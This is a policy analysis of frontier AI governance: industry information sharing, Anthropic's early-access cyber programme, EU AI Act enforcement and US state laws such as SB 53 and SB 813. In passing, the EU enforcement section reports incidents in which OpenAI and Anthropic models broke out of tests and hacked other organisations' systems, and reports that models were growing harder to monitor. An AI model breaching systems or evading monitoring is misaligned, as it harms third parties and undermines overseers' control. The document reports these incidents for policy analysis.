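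The clearinghouse accepts reports, but there is no public count of the flaws it has confirmed or the patches it has helped distribute. In August, Moussouris urged the government to establish a baseline, because without one nobody could tell later whether the programme had helped.

### The Frontier Model Forum

AI companies also share warnings with each other. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, days after signing the White House commitments, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum is funded by its members. It also created a fund of more than $10 million for safety research with several philanthropic donors.

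In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities of frontier models. For example, if one company discovers a way past its safeguards, it can warn the others before attackers try it on them. Antitrust law limits what competitors may coordinate, but such a warning doesn't require them to agree on prices or release dates.

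The forum also publishes reports on subjects such as risk thresholds and testing for dangerous capabilities. Outsiders can judge those reports, but they can't see how often members warn one another or how the recipients respond. In aviation, the FAA and the pilots' unions sit on the Commercial Aviation Safety Team alongside the airlines. The forum's members, by contrast, are all companies, so a government has to rely on them to pass on what they learn.

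### Who gets early access

Glasswing's launch partners were large American organisations, some with commercial ties to Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would sell access to Mythos Preview through their cloud services, and Amazon and Google are major investors in Anthropic. The programme let future customers try an expensive product while Anthropic paid for it. By May, Anthropic was also offering the tools developed in the programme to qualifying customers.

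Any sensible early-access list would include the makers of the main operating systems and cloud services, because a flaw in their software can affect billions of people. Their inclusion therefore doesn't show that Anthropic favoured its customers. The list also includes Google, which competes with Anthropic in AI, and the Linux Foundation, which is a non-profit. An equally important organisation that Anthropic turned away would be evidence of favouritism, but Anthropic hasn't published a list of refusals.

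Small organisations outside the programme still benefit when Microsoft or Mozilla fixes a product they use. They benefit less if they run specialised software that no partner has examined. The June order directs CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber tools, including the most capable models "where appropriate". Many of these organisations would also need engineers to act on the results. For some, basic security may matter more, since Gazlay says attackers still get into critical infrastructure with familiar methods.

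Foreign defenders also risk losing access. Anthropic planned to work with allied governments on expanding Glasswing, but the export controls of June 2026 showed that the US government could cut off foreign users at once. Selected American organisations were then the first to regain access to Mythos 5.

Under the June order, the government can help a developer choose the trusted partners who receive a covered model early. Officials could use this role to include a water utility that would never be a profitable customer. They could also use it to reward political allies, since the order sets no criteria for the choice. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run large cyber defence projects. Such a body would have no model to sell, and it could publish its criteria and hear appeals.

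### Overseeing a company the government relies on

A government that depends on a company's model for defence may hesitate to punish the company. CISA's staff already use a frontier model to study flaws. Anthropic has committed to giving federal officials advance access to some of its threat intelligence, according to SC Media. If only one company could supply these things, taking its model offline would put the government's own defences at risk.

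The government took that step anyway with the June export controls, so its dependence didn't prevent enforcement. That dependence may have led officials to lift the controls sooner, although they may also have done so because of Anthropic's new safeguards. The government would have more freedom to act if it could switch to another company's model. It would also need enough expertise of its own to question a supplier's account of a threat, which is difficult now that CISA has lost staff and the government's AI testing centre has so little money.

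### Would wider release help attackers first?

Supporters of restricted access say that releasing the model to everyone would favour attackers. An attacker needs only one useful flaw and can exploit it immediately, while a defender has to confirm the flaw, write a patch and get people to install it. A head start of $H$ weeks protects users against a flaw found on the first day only if

$$c + p + i \le H$$

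where $c$ is the time needed to check the flaw, $p$ the time to patch it and $i$ the time to install the patch. If everyone gets the model on the same day, $H$ is zero, and an attacker who finds the flaw quickly has weeks to use it.

Suppose checking a flaw takes one week and developing a patch takes two, the average that Anthropic gives for serious flaws. An organisation that installs the patch within four weeks is then protected within seven weeks in total, while one that waits 13 weeks is protected after 16. Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, was publicly released nine weeks after Mythos Preview was announced. Nine weeks would have been enough for the first organisation but not the second, although Fable's safeguards made it less useful to attackers and so extended the defenders' head start.

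This is a strong argument for a delay, but the delay can't last long. In May Anthropic said that no company had safeguards strong enough for a public release of such models, and it released Fable 5 with new safeguards 18 days later. It also expected many other companies to develop equally capable models soon. The argument also doesn't justify letting the developer choose which defenders get early access. A utility with custom control software gets a head start only if someone in the programme scans that software or the utility receives the model before its attackers do.

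## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

American developers can decline their own government's tests, but the European Union's AI Act places legal duties on them. A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they are meeting these duties. Companies helped to write the code, which makes this a case of co-regulation.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent questions to about 30 companies but had announced no fines.

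### What the Act requires and what the code adds

The Act applies to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the basic duties. Every provider must document its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

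Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, must also evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations.

The Act states these duties in a few lines, which the code turns into procedures in three chapters. The transparency chapter covers documentation, which signatories must generally provide within 14 days of a request, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice*. The copyright chapter covers complaints from rights holders and the collection of training data. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

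A developer following the safety chapter first writes a safety framework. The Seoul commitments contain the same idea, and the code shares some of their wording. The developer then tests each model, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and reports its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office before release. The chapter also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. For example, a company has two days to send a first report if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

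### What a signatory gains

A signatory can use the code to demonstrate compliance until the EU adopts formal technical standards. The EU's AI Act reserves a presumption of compliance for companies that follow those standards, so UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* goes too far in saying that signing the code should bring one. Mondaq also notes that following the code does not guarantee compliance.

The practical benefit of signing the code is predictability. In guidelines issued in July 2025, the Commission said it would focus on whether signatories were keeping to the code, and that it might take their commitments into account when setting fines. According to EUbusiness, it also promised to help providers during the first year, "in particular" those that adhered to the code.

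A company that refuses has to show the Commission that it meets the same duties in another adequate way. The guidelines suggest that it compare its own measures with the code's and explain the gaps. It should also expect more questions, since the AI Office will know less about its methods. A company that means to comply will therefore sign if

$$C_s \le C_a + S$$

where $C_s$ is the cost of following the code, $C_a$ the cost of designing and defending another method, and $S$ the cost of the extra scrutiny. Suppose another method would cost a company 9 and the extra scrutiny 5. It will sign if the code costs 12 and refuse if the code costs 20, perhaps because the code asks for things the company thinks the law doesn't.

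This condition, unlike Segerson and Miceli's, doesn't include the probability of a law, because the law already exists. Unlike a company that breaks its Seoul promise, one that abandons the code still has to comply with the Act, and the Commission can fine it if it doesn't.

### How the drafters worked

The Act gave the AI Office until 2 May 2025 to have a code ready. The office recruited 13 independent experts to chair the work, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. Nearly 1,000 participants joined from companies, universities, civil society groups and the creative industries. They divided into four working groups and held their first full meeting on 30 September 2024.

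The chairs published drafts in November, December and March. Participants discussed each one in online meetings and sent written comments. Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The final text came out more than two months late, just over three weeks before the duties took effect.

The first draft of the code listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The March draft moved it to a list of additional risks that companies would only have to consider. The final code lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks, but the code does not require them to assess discrimination.

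Companies had wanted a narrower list. The legal argument for one was that the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, and much weaker systems can also discriminate. In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected that the drafters were rewriting it, and called the change dangerous and undemocratic.

The rule on outside testing stayed in the code despite stronger opposition. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, criticised it in February 2025 as one of several demands that went beyond the Act. The March draft still called for an external assessment of a model's systemic risks. The final code requires only an external evaluation of the model, with two exceptions. A company can skip the evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it could not find a qualified evaluator after a proper search.

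### The charge of privileged access

In April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accused the Commission of giving large technology companies privileged access to the drafting. They pointed to the separate workshops, where developers could argue their case directly to the chairs. Civil society groups mostly had to compete for attention in meetings with hundreds of participants, where an online poll helped decide which questions the chairs answered. The two groups blamed this access for the weaker text.

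When the Commission set up the process, it explained the workshops by saying that providers were the main addressees of the code and that all participants would be able to see the minutes. The chairs presented the drafts as their own independent work, informed by comments from every group of participants.

Meeting developers separately makes sense because only they know how long a test takes or which security measures would stop their engineers from working. But this is a better reason to ask them for facts than to give them extra time to argue about which risks belong in the code. Minutes of these meetings help others respond to the developers' arguments, but only after the chairs have heard them.

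The changes are consistent with the campaigners' account but do not prove it. Discrimination moved down the list, as companies wanted, but the code kept the outside evaluation and a copyright chapter that several developers disliked. No public record links each edit to the comments behind it, so it is hard to separate the effect of the workshops from that of written comments or the chairs' own views. The general evidence on lobbying gives reason for suspicion, but a pattern that lobbying could explain is not enough to meet the strict definition of capture.

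### Who signed and who refused

The Commission's first list, published in August 2025, had a little over two dozen companies. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Amazon, IBM, Cohere and the German company Aleph Alpha were also on the first list, but no large Chinese developer was. (The more than 180 organisations that Help Net Security mentions signed a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.)

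Some companies signed reluctantly. Walker said Google would sign but remained worried that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It supported the code's work on safety but called other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright rules an overreach. It therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

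On 18 July 2025, Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". His objection about scope has merit, at least on outside testing. The Act's binding text requires providers to evaluate their models, and its preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing", which suggests that a company could do the testing itself.

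By refusing to sign, Meta avoids the code's specific procedures, but it gains little from free-riding because its rivals' signatures don't exempt it from the Act. Outsiders can't tell whether the refusal has brought Meta closer scrutiny, since the Commission has not published the names of the companies it questioned.

### The Commission's powers and staff

The Commission can require documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or remove it from the European market. The maximum fine for a provider with worldwide annual turnover $T$, in euros, is

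$$F_{\max} = \max(15{,}000{,}000,\ 0.03\,T)$$

as WSGR Data Advisor (2026) sets out. The percentage matters once turnover passes €500 million. A company with turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* gives a top rate of 7%, but that applies to other violations, such as using AI in ways the Act bans.

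Losing access to the European market could cost a developer more than a fine. It would also deprive European businesses of a product they rely on, so the Commission has reason to cut off access only in serious cases.

The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough. The AI Office can use independent experts when it tests a model. The Commission appoints these experts under rules in force since 10 August, which are described in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. For the routine external evaluation under the code, the company instead finds the evaluator itself and may pay them.

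The office is small for this work. Before enforcement began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

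The office also has other sources of information, which could reveal problems that a company leaves out of its reports. The European Commission has recruited a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, who can alert the office to systemic risks. The panel includes Bengio and at least two others who led the drafting of the code. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, people working with AI providers can report violations through a secure whistleblower tool, and companies that build on another developer's model have their own channel.

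### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Another law firm's account, Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, gives 29 August, but that must be too late, since the press was already reporting the requests on 26 August.

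One set of questions concerned safety. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked how companies prevented people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored a model after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said some providers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

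The other set went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions about copyright. Euractiv counts more than 30 recipients for this set alone. However, TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Virkkunen spoke of about 10 companies for safety and about 20 for copyright. Her figures fit better with *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026), in which a Commission spokesman put the total for both subjects at more than 30.

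OpenAI and Anthropic then became the main test case. Both had disclosed over the summer that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews, as cited by Constantin.

On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that both companies had replied by 24 November.

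Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The report relied on unnamed sources, and a spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. Proceedings would also strain relations with the United States, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

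### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act applies to these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin say this exemption puts the escapes out of the Commission's reach.

The opposing argument rests on Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

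The second reading fits the purpose of the law better, because a model that breaks out of a test can harm strangers before its release, and a duty that began only on release would come too late to protect them. But the exemption is explicit, and a court might hesitate to read it so narrowly when fines are at stake. The answer may also depend on whether the model is already on sale, since the exemption doesn't clearly cover new tests of such a model.

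By signing the code, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. This makes it harder for either company to argue credibly that its testing is a purely private matter. But the Commission can fine them only for breaking the Act, so if the Act doesn't cover a test, this part of the code is little stronger than a pledge.

### Has the law changed conduct?

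Companies have had to publish a summary of the training data for new models since August 2025, but for a year the Commission couldn't punish those that didn't. Euractiv reports that many published little or nothing. The legal duty alone evidently wasn't enough for some of them, and the response to the August requests will show whether the prospect of a fine works better.

The law appears to have given European officials more information about incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the summer's hacks before making them public, The Indian Express reports. They might have done so without a law, but the Act required them to report serious incidents. But Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents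 were doing.

Examples of a company running a test or delaying a release because of the Act are harder to find. Both companies had signed the code, and their duties had applied for almost a year when their models escaped. The rules might have prevented other escapes, but signing the code did not guarantee a secure test environment.

Much of the work the code requires is also hard to see from outside. Mistral, for example, signed the code in 2025, but that December METR still listed it among companies without a published safety framework. Mistral may not have broken any rule, because the code requires companies to send their frameworks to the AI Office but to publish only a summary, and only where necessary to deal with a risk.

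A company can also satisfy some provisions with paperwork alone. The code calls for dividing responsibility for risk into four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Assigning these roles is easy, but it makes a model safer only if the people named have the authority and resources to stop something. More than a year after the code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers companies a checklist for this commitment and says the division of roles most needs clarifying.

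In an open letter described by Uuk, signatories including three non-profit groups, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell argue that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves. They ask the EU to develop the ability to check companies' claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office has the legal power to examine a model directly, but it has not announced any use of that power.

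The best evidence on conduct may be in the replies that OpenAI and Anthropic sent in November, because the Commission asked them directly what they had changed. The Commission has not published the replies. Even a long list of changes would not show how many the companies made because of the Act and how many they made in response to recent hacking by their models.

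## State laws on frontier AI and the coalitions for and against them

Congress has not passed an equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so the main binding American rules for frontier developers come from the states. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a frontier AI bill that most of the industry had fought. A year later he signed a milder one, SB 53, which Anthropic supported. By September 2026 OpenAI was also backing California bills, while asking Congress for a single national rule.

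### Why SB 1047 failed

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or damage of at least $500 million.

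The bill's supporters included AI safety groups, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and Elon Musk of xAI. Google, Meta, OpenAI, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the main technology trade groups opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Start-ups and academics feared that developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, would be held responsible for how other people used them. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government.

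In August 2024 Wiener tried to split the opposition by amending the bill. He removed criminal penalties for false statements, dropped a proposed new agency, and narrowed the attorney general's power to act before any harm had occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for changes of this kind, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the larger opponents still opposed it.

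In his veto message, quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), Newsom questioned whether a law should single out models by their cost and computing power rather than by the risks they pose. This objection can't fully explain why he vetoed that bill and signed SB 53, because SB 53 also has a computing threshold and differs from the vetoed bill more in the duties it imposes.

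### The governor's experts and SB 53

When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts what to do instead. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047, led the group with Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. In June 2025 they recommended public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers, incident reporting and outside assessment. In a passage that the California State Senate quoted, they wrote that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown since their draft in March.

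The report made a second veto harder to justify because experts Newsom had chosen, including one critic of SB 1047, now favoured several of that bill's measures. Wiener already had a smaller bill under way, SB 53, and added disclosure requirements to it after the report came out.

| | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports to the state | Yes | Yes |
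| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model | Yes | No |
| Annual outside audit | Yes | No |

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which reassured start-ups. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

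An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they were following their own safety plans, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The attorney general would have received the results. Before the bill passed, legislators removed the audit requirement, which was the only one that would have regularly brought an outsider into the company.

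Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. It already published a safety framework, so it stood to gain from a rule requiring developers to publish one, like the bootleggers in Yandle's theory of regulation. However, it had also backed the much more demanding SB 1047, with reservations.

OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. In August 2025, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom, mainly to ask that California treat companies as compliant with state law if they had signed the EU's code or made a testing agreement with the federal government (Lehane, 2025). The bill met a small part of this request by letting the state accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. The California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade groups still opposed the bill.

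### The bargain in New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version, like SB 1047, barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. New York kept a few stricter terms, such as requiring developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

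In May 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which has much the same disclosure duties as SB 53 but also requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, a requirement California had removed. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the auditor can see everything it reasonably needs. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the law, assess the developer's internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest. The attorney general and the state's emergency agency can read the whole report, while the public gets a summary.

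OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315. Anthropic's position had changed since 2024, when it wrote that it was "not obvious" what testing regime would work. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the risks were now "clearly here" and called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties.

The state mainly learns from this kind of audit whether a company does what it promised. A developer that writes an undemanding safety plan and follows it can expect a good report, much as chemical plants could pass Responsible Care's certification without emitting less. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor.

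### Private regulators with a public licence

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a more ambitious use of private overseers, which they call "regulatory markets". It would work as follows:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show that their methods achieve this outcome.
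3. Every company in the industry has to buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The government checks the regulators' results and withdraws the licence of any that fall short.

The argument for this is that officials can decide how much risk the public should bear, but can't keep up with the techniques for reducing it. Competition would reward regulators that find cheaper or better methods. Unlike the Boeing employees who approved designs for the FAA, the overseers would work for separate firms that could lose their licences.

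The scheme depends heavily on the first and last steps. A government can compare regulators' records on self-driving cars by counting crashes, but it can't do the same for preventing an AI-assisted pandemic, which it hopes will never happen. For the gravest risks, it would have to judge the regulators' methods, which takes the expertise that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

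California's SB 813 began in 2025 as a voluntary version of this idea. The bill offered companies protection from lawsuits to encourage them to hire a private overseer. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, gave up most of that protection over the next 17 months.

| Version | Effect of an audit in court | State body in charge |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeats claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct | Attorney general |
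| May 2025 | Creates a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which a victim can rebut | Attorney general |
| January 2026 | None listed in the Senate's summary | A new commission |
| July 2026 | Relevant but not conclusive | A seven-member commission |
| As signed, September 2026 | Relevant but not conclusive | Government Operations Agency |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee used a hypothetical case to show how broadly the bill's first draft would block lawsuits. In it, a company buys certified software for self-driving vehicles, notices serious safety problems and sends the vehicles out anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the software's developer. The private certifier might lose its designation, but the bill provided no other penalty.

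The draft's sponsor, the organisation Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers and said only a handful of bodies were likely to qualify. Applicants would have audited their own independence from the AI industry. The attorney general would have had to designate at least one applicant and could not have changed the applicants' plans.

The proposal drew opposition from groups that rarely agree. Trial lawyers and children's advocates objected to giving companies immunity. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a trade group, complained that the standards were vague and that the certifying bodies excluded industry. The Consumer Attorneys of California suggested letting companies argue in court that they had followed good standards, without granting them immunity for doing so. The final law is close to that suggestion.

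As of July 2026, California's SB 813 would have created a commission to write two levels of safety standard, one for legal compliance and one for companies that did substantially more. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and both standards. The Business Software Alliance welcomed these changes in its *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), but still opposed the bill. It warned that if courts could consider an audit, companies would feel they had to get one. The Assembly passed the bill 67 to 6 on 30 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*.

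OpenAI announced its support in Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September, the day Newsom signed the bill and too late to win it any votes in the legislature. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed as a supporter or opponent in July. OpenAI belongs to the Business Software Alliance, which had opposed the bill to the end. A company doesn't control its trade association, but legislators had heard the association's objections for weeks before OpenAI announced its support.

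### What California enacted

The law (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will designate "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider their technical expertise and how they manage conflicts of interest. The organizations may charge the companies they assess "reasonable market rates", but payment can't depend on the result. The state must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

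SB 813 licenses these organisations but, unlike Hadfield and Clark's proposal, neither requires developers to hire one nor sets the outcome the organisations should achieve. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary and presents it as carrying out a recommendation of the governor's expert group.

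Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. According to CIO Dive, it creates a state registry of AI auditors. Registered auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company in which they have a financial interest, according to the bill's official summary, published by CalMatters. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration. These rules address the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the main one remains because the company still selects and pays its auditor.

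### Whether verifiers would compete by being lenient

The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned in 2025 of a "race to the bottom", in which verifiers lower their standards to attract clients. A verifier has a financial reason to stay strict if

$$q \times L \ge g$$

where $g$ is the extra profit it could make by being lenient, $L$ is the value of its licence and $q$ is the chance that the state notices and takes the licence away. Suppose leniency would bring in $2 million and the licence is worth $10 million. The verifier will stay strict if it sees at least a 20% chance of losing the licence.

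In a regulatory market, a licence is valuable because every company must hire a licence holder. But under SB 813, a verifier that loses its state designation can still sell audits. If the designation is worth only $4 million, the state needs a 50% chance of catching lenient verifiers to deter them. That may be hard, because verifiers' annual reports to the state cover their methods, governance and funding, but not their audit results.

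Dropping the liability shield, however, reduces the incentive to shop for a lenient verifier. Under the first draft, a certificate from the most lenient verifier would have blocked a lawsuit as well as one from the strictest. Now a court can consider how thorough the audit was, so a company that expects to be sued has some reason to pay for a rigorous one.

Verifiers can also depend on a company for more than their fee. When METR investigated how OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 worth of computing credits that OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The case shows that a thorough investigation can be too expensive for a small non-profit without help, and that the company under investigation may be the readiest source of it, though it doesn't show that METR went easy on OpenAI.

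In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic suggested public or pooled funding for evaluators so that they don't depend on any one developer. A state could also assign verifiers to companies. In either case, verifiers would no longer win business by pleasing the companies they examine, but the government would have to choose good verifiers itself.

### The money behind the coalitions

Both sides have also put money into elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million pledged. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports a national framework in place of differing state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly and was running for Congress.

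In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and is led by two former members of Congress, one from each party. By then, Leading the Future had spent about $1.1 million on advertisements against Bores, and Public First Action was spending $450,000 to support him.

Announced donations are a poor guide to what the groups spend. Super PACs report donations to the Federal Election Commission when they receive the money, not when donors pledge it. Public First Action, a non-profit, can keep most of its donors' names private. In *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, Butler (2025) puts the industry's 2025 spending on political committees at "hundreds of millions of dollars", but he gives no breakdown and leads a group that campaigns against the industry's position.

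The donations also make OpenAI's position harder to determine. Brockman gave his own money, not the company's, but it funds a campaign against the kind of state law that OpenAI now says it wants. Legislators may reasonably wonder which position OpenAI's leaders would defend if the two conflicted.

### Attempts to override state law

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. State legislatures had more than 781 AI bills pending at the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). That summer Senator Ted Cruz proposed a provision in the federal budget bill that would have taken funding from states that enforced AI laws during the next ten years. California legislators from both parties called a ban of this kind "reckless, unnecessary, and likely unconstitutional"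 in the California State Assembly's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California’s Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025). On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026) reports that supporters of preempting state AI laws tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill and failed. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Roll Call that the main objection had been that "you can't preempt something with nothing", meaning that Congress had been asked to remove state protections without providing any of its own.

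President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. The order relied on these measures because only Congress can preempt state law outright. Both Republicans and Democrats objected. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said an executive order couldn't block the states. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* found that several of the order's main steps had stalled by May 2026.

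Legal pressure may have led Colorado to weaken the broad AI law it passed in 2024. xAI and the Justice Department both sued the state. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement without many of the original safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado had already postponed the original law once because its own politicians had doubts, so the lawsuits may only have sped up the change.

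In June two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a draft bill that offered concessions to the states' defenders in return for limits on state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the bill would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI, but not how it is used. Large developers would have had to admit licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the rules. The bill would also have provided $300 million over three years for the federal testing centre, about ten times its current funding.

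The two members' later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 cover much the same subjects.

### Why companies accept state laws and still want a federal one

A company that complies with one state's frontier law spends less on the next if the two are alike. Let $C$ be the cost of meeting the first law, $n$ the number of other states with laws, and $d$ the average extra cost of each. A national rule that replaced them all, at a cost of $F$, would save the company money if

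$$F < C + n \times d$$

Suppose the first state law costs 10. If nine other states copy it closely and each adds 1, the total is 19, which is less than a national rule costing 25. If each of the nine writes its own version and adds 5, the total is 55, and the national rule is the less expensive option.

This helps explain what OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) welcomed the frontier bills in California, New York and Illinois as steps towards a common national baseline. By supporting states that follow California's model, OpenAI keeps $d$ low while it waits for Congress to act. It also helps shape the text that Congress is likely to borrow.

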